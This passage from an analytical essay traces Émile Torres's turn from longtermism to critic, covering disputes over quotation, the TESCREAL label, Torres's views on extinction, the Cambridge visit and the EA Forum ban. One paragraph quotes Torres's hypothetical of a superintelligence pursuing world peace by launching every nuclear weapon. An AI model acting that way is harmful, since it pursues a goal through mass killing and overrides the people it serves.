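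Torres is right that Beckstead's proviso limits his conclusion without removing it. The racial label is much harder to defend. As Balwit pointed out, Beckstead gave the two lives equal value in themselves and compared only their effects, which might favour saving lives in poor countries. One forum reader guessed that they do, because birth rates there are higher and a larger population speeds up long-run growth. Another rejected Torres's label but still found the passage "somewhat incendiary" and "a large bullet to bite". Beckstead's reasoning can make whom we should save depend on how productive people are, and many would object to that whichever country it favoured.

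### Disputes over quotation

Balwit accused Torres of repeatedly quoting longtermists out of context. For example, Torres had written in Current Affairs that within "Bostrom's longtermist framework" the first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk, but had left out the words "For standard utilitarians" that begin Bostrom's sentence. Torres replied that they were criticising the view Bostrom had set out, not Bostrom himself, and that utilitarianism is central to that view. But readers of the essay could not have known that Bostrom's statement was conditional. Bostrom's stronger claims in his 2013 article would have been better evidence.

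Torres also quoted Greaves and MacAskill as writing that we can often ignore the effects of our actions over the first 100 or even 1,000 years, except as "tie-breakers". In *Phil Torres’ article*, a forum thread about the essay, a reader who generally agreed with longtermism asked for the statement to be removed because it might help someone excuse an atrocity. Another reader then pointed out that Greaves and MacAskill had already removed it from the current version of their paper, so Torres had quoted real words, but from an outdated draft.

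Häggström also complained in the same thread, writing that Torres had repeatedly used his work to give "the misleading impression that I share his anti-longtermism view". He said he had objected to this at length in 2020 without success. In Current Affairs, Torres had cited Häggström's warning without mentioning that Häggström supports longtermism. Three months later, in Aeon, Torres did acknowledge that Häggström "perplexingly" tends to speak favourably of it. Balwit did not find this perplexing, and took Häggström's warning as evidence that longtermists discuss the dangers of their own ideas.

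### What Torres kept and dropped

Torres continued to warn about extinction and, for a time, about AI. In *A Harmful Idea* they put the probability of extinction this century at perhaps 15 to 25 per cent, well below their 2015 figure of around 50 per cent but still very high. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres 2017) had defended AI-safety research against the sceptic Michael Shermer, and Torres returned to the subject in the Washington Post in August 2022. Tangermann, in *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*, quoted one of Torres's examples, a superintelligence that tries to achieve world peace by launching every nuclear weapon, since there can be no war without people. Torres wrote that AI research "must slow down, or even pause", and that governments should step in if researchers refused.

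That was a large change from 2016, when Torres had dismissed moratoria. In Aeon they had argued that technology is far more likely to destroy humanity than to save it. Balwit replied that many longtermists would agree and would slow technology if they could, but since they can't stop it alone, they try to speed up protective technologies and delay dangerous ones. A commenter on *The Phil Torres essay in Aeon attacking longtermism might be good* added that Torres's own outlook seemed to call for shrinking the economy, which most people might find even stranger than longtermism.

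Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru later placed longtermism in a group of seven related ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article in Asterisk, objected that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all, although an effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without being a transhumanist.

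In their book *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres explained why extinction would be bad. Torres (2025) applied this account to AI in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction, Would That Be So Bad?*, distinguishing "Going Extinct", the process of dying out, from "Being Extinct", the state that follows. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process causes suffering or cuts lives short. On a further-loss view, the absence of humanity is also bad. The philosopher Derek Parfit held such a view, and thought it far worse for everyone to die than for 99 per cent of people to die, because the whole future would be lost too. Pro-extinctionists believe it would be better if humanity no longer existed, though most oppose killing anyone to achieve this.

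Torres holds an equivalence view "with some qualifications". They would see nothing bad in extinction if everyone freely decided not to have children, but would find it "absolutely horrendous" if a superintelligence killed everyone. Torres adds that people who knew they were the last might suffer a special despair, since nobody could comfort them by saying that it was not the end of the world. Torres can therefore strongly favour preventing extinction without counting possible future lives. They qualify the equivalence view with some sympathy for a further-loss view they call "humanism" and for pro-extinctionist arguments, but deny being a pro-extinctionist.

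In the same paper, Torres warned that people who agree on preventing "human extinction" may mean different things by the term. Greaves and MacAskill count as human any descendants with a comparable moral status, even non-biological ones, so an AI of that kind could kill all eight billion of us without causing human extinction in their sense. Torres suggested that some versions of longtermism might therefore count as pro-extinctionist. Torres themselves had hoped in 2016 that a wiser posthuman species would replace ours.

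Torres has also become less worried about AI as a cause of extinction. In the 2025 paper they described themselves as "quite skeptical of the 'AI doomer' stance", citing among other work their own article from June 2023, published less than a year after their warning in the Washington Post. They dismissed *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superintelligence might lead to catastrophe, as mostly science fiction, partly because every detail added to a story makes it less likely to be true. That is a good reason to doubt any one scenario, but not to doubt the more general warning Torres gave in 2022.

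## How does Torres explain the change, and who disputes the explanation?

Torres says they lost faith in longtermism in 2019, after several months at a leading centre for existential-risk research. Two researchers who fell out with Torres around then attribute the later attacks at least partly to personal grievance.

### A substitute for religion

Torres has said that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole" after they left the evangelical faith of their childhood. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), they call themselves an "ardent apostate" from the TESCREAL movement.

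Torres gave a fuller account to the journalist Tom Midlane in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), an interview for the British magazine Tribune. They said they had been a "true believer", and a longtermist before the word existed. They had worked as a research assistant to the futurist Ray Kurzweil on his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Almost everyone they knew in the community wore a tag asking for their body to be frozen after death, in the hope of being revived one day. Torres never signed up, mainly because it cost too much. When they left, they expected to miss the sense of purpose, the hope for humanity's distant future and the chance of living forever, but they told Midlane that they don't, and that they now feel more connected to life on Earth.

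In 2016 Torres had remembered this a little differently, saying that the religious overtones of transhumanism put them off at first. Both memories could be accurate, since someone who has left a church may distrust a substitute and still come to want one. But the later memory also closely matches Torres's later theory. In June 2023 Torres argued in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that twentieth-century atheists invented transhumanism because their lives lacked the meaning and hope that religion had provided. Torres's own experience may have helped them understand the movement's history, or the theory may have influenced how they remember the experience.

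### Different accounts of the break

In an October 2021 Aeon essay, Torres used their change of mind as a credential. A MetaFilter thread, *mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life* (2021), quotes the passage in which Torres claims to be a former longtermist who published "an entire book" four years earlier defending the general idea. This fairly describes their 2017 textbook.

Torres told Midlane that they first criticised longtermism in public at the end of 2019, after spending three or four months at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. Torres said they left thinking, "Something's not right here," although one might expect such a visit to strengthen a believer's faith. They did not tell Midlane what had seemed wrong. The 2019 date excludes their objections to maxipok and space settlement from 2017 and 2018, which is reasonable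 because Torres still accepted the enormous value of the distant future at the time.

At a live event for Truthdig in 2023, Torres instead emphasised that they had spent many years in the movement without exploring all of it, and had perhaps been "a bit oblivious" to how common racism, ableism and similar attitudes were. For example, several leading longtermists had approvingly cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*. Torres said this surprised them once they began working with Gebru on the TESCREAL paper. It seems almost certain that this work began after Torres's essays of 2021, in which case the discovery can't have caused the break.

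Torres was already partly aware of the problem before then. In the comments on *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, Torres wrote in 2021 that they had consulted scholars of white supremacy before publishing their criticism of Beckstead, and that all of them, including some at Princeton, had been "shocked and appalled" by the passage about saving lives in rich countries. So Torres's later surprise must have been about how widespread such views were.

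One of Torres's objections is older still. In *Highway to Hell*, an interview with Population Balance, Torres saw a "great irony" in longtermists blaming technology for most of the new dangers and then looking to more technology for the solution. Torres said they were "very aware" of this while still contributing to the longtermist literature, and in 2016 they had themselves recommended human enhancement and friendly superintelligence. They evidently knew of this objection for years before finding it decisive.

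These accounts are compatible, since Torres could have had an old doubt, lost confidence in Cambridge and found more reasons afterwards. But none explains in detail what changed Torres's mind in 2019, the year that matters most.

Torres has a separate explanation for campaigning so hard. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, they conceded that nobody in the movement had been calling for pre-emptive violence or mass surveillance in 2021, and that these were "just provocative ideas buried in the academic literature". By 2023, Torres argued, the movement had tens of billions of dollars and was gaining influence in foreign policy circles and the United Nations, so the danger was no longer hypothetical. In the June 2023 essay for Truthdig, they wrote that as a former participant they felt "a moral obligation to educate people". They also wrote that they had taken part "over the past decade",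 which, taken literally, would put their departure after their own attacks of 2021.

### The Future of Life Institute and the cost of dissent

Torres also says that the field punished them for disagreeing. In a November 2022 Politico article by Gian Volpicelli about Musk-backed groups lobbying in Europe, Torres said that one of the groups, the Future of Life Institute, had ousted them and removed their articles from its website. Torres said this happened after they had turned against techno-optimism and begun to favour ideas such as a moratorium on AI development.

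Torres clearly once wrote for the institute, and the biography in Danaylov (2023), *Émile Torres on Transhumanism, Longtermism and Existential Risks*, also mentions it. Torres's explanation for the break is harder to confirm. If a moratorium was part of the disagreement, the break must have come after 2016, when Torres still thought moratoria unfeasible. In 2023, the institute itself called for AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. It may have been less open to the idea earlier, or may have objected to something else in Torres's criticism.

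In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres wrote that people can disagree about details within the longtermist framework, but that "if you question the framework itself, you're in trouble". They argued that Balwit would have lost her chance of future funding or another position at Bostrom's institute if she had agreed with Torres, and that critics like Torres would "never get an EA grant". Torres concluded that the movement's money and its dislike of criticism had made honest debate about longtermism almost impossible.

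Researchers may well hesitate to criticize the people who pay them, and a movement with few large donors makes this worse. But Torres's claim about Balwit is a guess about what would have happened. Evidence that funders had rejected qualified critics because of their views would be much stronger.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, makes nearly the opposite accusation. He told Religion News Service that scholars have seldom engaged seriously with the TESCREAL idea because Torres and Gebru use social media "to attack anyone who disagrees with them". Torres replied that the idea is fairly new and that people are increasingly using it. They said that whether their approach was polemical was "in the eye of the beholder", and that there was good reason to be "a bit upset" about such a powerful movement.

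### The charge of grievance

The main challenge to Torres's sincerity came in March 2021, in the comments on *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*. Belfield had called the mini-book polemical but also insightful and thought-provoking. John Halstead, a researcher and prominent contributor to the EA Forum, thought this far too generous. He wrote that Torres accused people of white supremacy because of "personal vendettas", and that Torres's arguments "are not sincere". He said that after he once criticised Torres, Torres spent much of the next two years calling him a white supremacist.

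Halstead also argued that Torres spared former colleagues at CSER, many of whom were longtermists too, because they had not slighted Torres. But Torres might simply have had less to object to in their work. Belfield, who worked at CSER, wanted to give climate change and nuclear weapons a higher priority than Ord did, for example. Halstead also did not explain how Bostrom or Beckstead, two of the mini-book's main targets, had wronged Torres.

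Torres denied ever calling Halstead a white supremacist and described the accusation as "an egregious and defamatory lie". They said that the criticism of Beckstead was not their own and that they were relaying what any expert on white supremacy would say. Another user replied that it certainly read as Torres's own claim in the mini-book. Some of this dispute may come from Torres's broad definition of white supremacy.

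Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's co-director, said his own impression supported Halstead's case. He had objected publicly to how Torres described Halstead, Häggström, Beckstead, Ord and others. He wrote that Torres made comments about his "whiteness" and insinuations about his "real" reasons for objecting only after he had done so. He also said Torres had told him he owed them an apology for not taking their side, but later added that this was his subjective interpretation of Torres's messages. Torres called his statements lies and posted screenshots of their correspondence.

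Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it reasonable to ask what assumptions longtermism had taken from its origins in elite British universities and American tech communities, and he wanted people from other backgrounds to challenge it. But he complained that Torres made such a discussion impossible, because anyone who disagreed looked like a white supremacist "closing ranks". As an Irish person from a culture marked by colonialism, he found the accusation so upsetting that he could not continue the argument. He feared that Torres was driving away people who might have helped to reform the field.

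One commenter accused Torres of a double standard. Torres had condemned a whole field over one paragraph in Beckstead's thesis, but in 2015 had written for H+ Magazine about the catastrophe that might follow if 1 per cent of the world's Muslims held "active apocalyptic" views. The commenter considered this much worse than anything in Beckstead, partly because Torres wrote it for a wide public. The commenter thought Torres's views on Islam had since become more nuanced, but that Torres had never judged their own work as severely as Beckstead's.

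This is a strong objection to Torres's fairness but weaker evidence of insincerity, because people who change their minds often become harsh critics of their former views. Such a convert should still be willing to name their own old articles and judge them by the new standard.

### How Torres described the Cambridge visit

Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote in the thread that Torres "was never staff at CSER", only a visitor for a couple of months, and had misrepresented themselves in various media as working there. He said it was unclear whether this was deliberate. Torres replied that it had happened only on Facebook, where they had forgotten to update their profile after leaving. They said they had corrected it when Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed it out, but later acknowledged some delay. Ó hÉigeartaigh then found a LinkedIn profile that still listed Torres as a "Researcher" at the centre.

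Torres said they had forgotten that the LinkedIn profile existed and would delete it. The profile also listed them as writing for the magazine Motherboard and living in Carrboro, North Carolina, neither of which had been true for years. Someone must have edited the profile in 2019 or later, because it mentioned CSER, but two years of neglect would explain the rest. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that it might be an oversight.

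The visit itself is less disputed. Danaylov describes Torres as a "Visiting Scholar" at CSER for several months in 2019, and Torres later estimated that the visit lasted three or four months. Ó hÉigeartaigh had authorised it. Torres could see how the centre worked without being on the staff, so the dispute over their title does little to undermine their account of becoming disillusioned there.

### The forum ban

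The EA Forum's moderators banned Torres for one year, until 12 May 2022. They cited "a pattern of antagonistic behavior" and several comments in the thread in which Torres had sworn, implied that Ó hÉigeartaigh was a jerk and repeatedly accused him of lying. After reading material from both sides, they judged the disputed statements "open to interpretation but clearly not deliberate lies". They said that the ban was unrelated to Torres's academic work, which other users could still post, quote and argue for.

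The moderators also warned Halstead for making serious accusations without evidence. He had since shown them evidence in private, and the lead moderator considered his claims broadly correct. The moderator added that if Halstead had linked to one of Torres's published papers, readers would have seen that Torres's denial was wrong.

Several users protested. Halstead said that sharing private messages without Torres's permission would have been a breach of privacy, and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked why he had not been warned, since he had also made claims without evidence. The lead moderator then apologised to Halstead, saying that "warning" had been the wrong word and that Halstead's comment had been valuable despite its lack of evidence. The moderator still wanted users to give evidence for personal accusations, whoever the target was.

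The thread gives some support to both sides of the argument about dissent. Halstead suggested that if anyone deserved a sanction, it was people such as Beard and Kemp at CSER, who had kept working with Torres. Torres had complained about this kind of pressure. But the lead moderator said he could hardly imagine punishing academics for their choice of collaborators, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had already refused to forbid his staff to work with Torres, citing academic freedom, though he had stopped working with Torres himself. He wrote that Torres had publicly claimed to have "no doubt" that CSER employees who disagreed with him would lose their jobs.

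The lead moderator mentioned having had several unpleasant exchanges with Torres. He wrote that a stranger who compared Halstead's and Torres's comments, and the votes on them, might decide that Halstead was a popular insider and that the community was cancelling Torres for "wrongthink". He thought this conclusion was mistaken and wanted evidence to be public partly to prevent it.

### Testing the grievance account against the dates

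Halstead's remark about "the last two years" dates the start of his quarrel with Torres to about 2019. Torres announced their paper against maxipok in 2017 and published the case against settling space in 2018. Both came before the quarrels that Halstead and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe, so a grievance that began in 2019 cannot explain these objections.

The dates support Torres's explanation less well for the larger change, which came between the Salon essay against Pinker in January 2019 and the mini-book of early 2021. Torres's visit to Cambridge, their first public criticism of longtermism and the start of the quarrels all happened around the same time, so either disillusionment or resentment could have come first, and each could have strengthened the other.

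Ó hÉigeartaigh says that he objected after Torres criticised Beckstead, Ord and others, and that Torres then turned on him. Their quarrel therefore cannot have caused the criticism he was objecting to. His account is good evidence of how Torres treated people who disagreed, but much weaker evidence that Torres's arguments began as revenge.

The break with the Future of Life Institute could also have left Torres resentful, but Torres says they disagreed with the institute first and lost their place there as a result. A critic might suspect that the hostility came after the break. The institute's alleged removal of the articles is consistent with either order.

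### Does the motive matter?

Some of Torres's opponents accept that the change of view was sincere. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, who wrote the Asterisk article against the TESCREAL idea, called the subject "a personal issue for Torres" but said that Torres had become convinced that longtermism was deeply harmful. Brennan still complained to Religion News Service about Torres's "level of vitriol and condescension".

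Torres's reported giving is also evidence of their sincerity. According to Danaylov, they care strongly about global poverty and have pledged to give away everything they earn above $35,000 a year. In the interview with Midlane, they objected that longtermism gives billionaires an excuse to neglect the 700 million people in extreme poverty. Someone who keeps such a pledge probably means that objection, whatever they feel about former colleagues.

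Others in the 2021 thread thought motive was largely irrelevant. One wrote that it can make sense to engage with arguments "whatever their motivation", at least if other people take them seriously. The compiler of a syllabus that included the mini-book disliked some of its tone and arguments, but said it had provoked important thoughts for him and other committed longtermists. Another user agreed that the book was worth discussing. In 2022 he stood by that judgment, but added that Torres's later articles showed "increasing levels of bad faith" and that he now had more sympathy for people who preferred not to engage.

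Torres's motives do not affect the strength of Torres's philosophical arguments, such as those about whether we lose anything when possible people never come to exist. Motives matter more when readers have to rely on Torres's word, as they do for much of what Torres says about the Future of Life Institute and the months in Cambridge. The earlier disputes over quotation are a reason to check such claims where possible, even for readers who believe that Torres is sincere.
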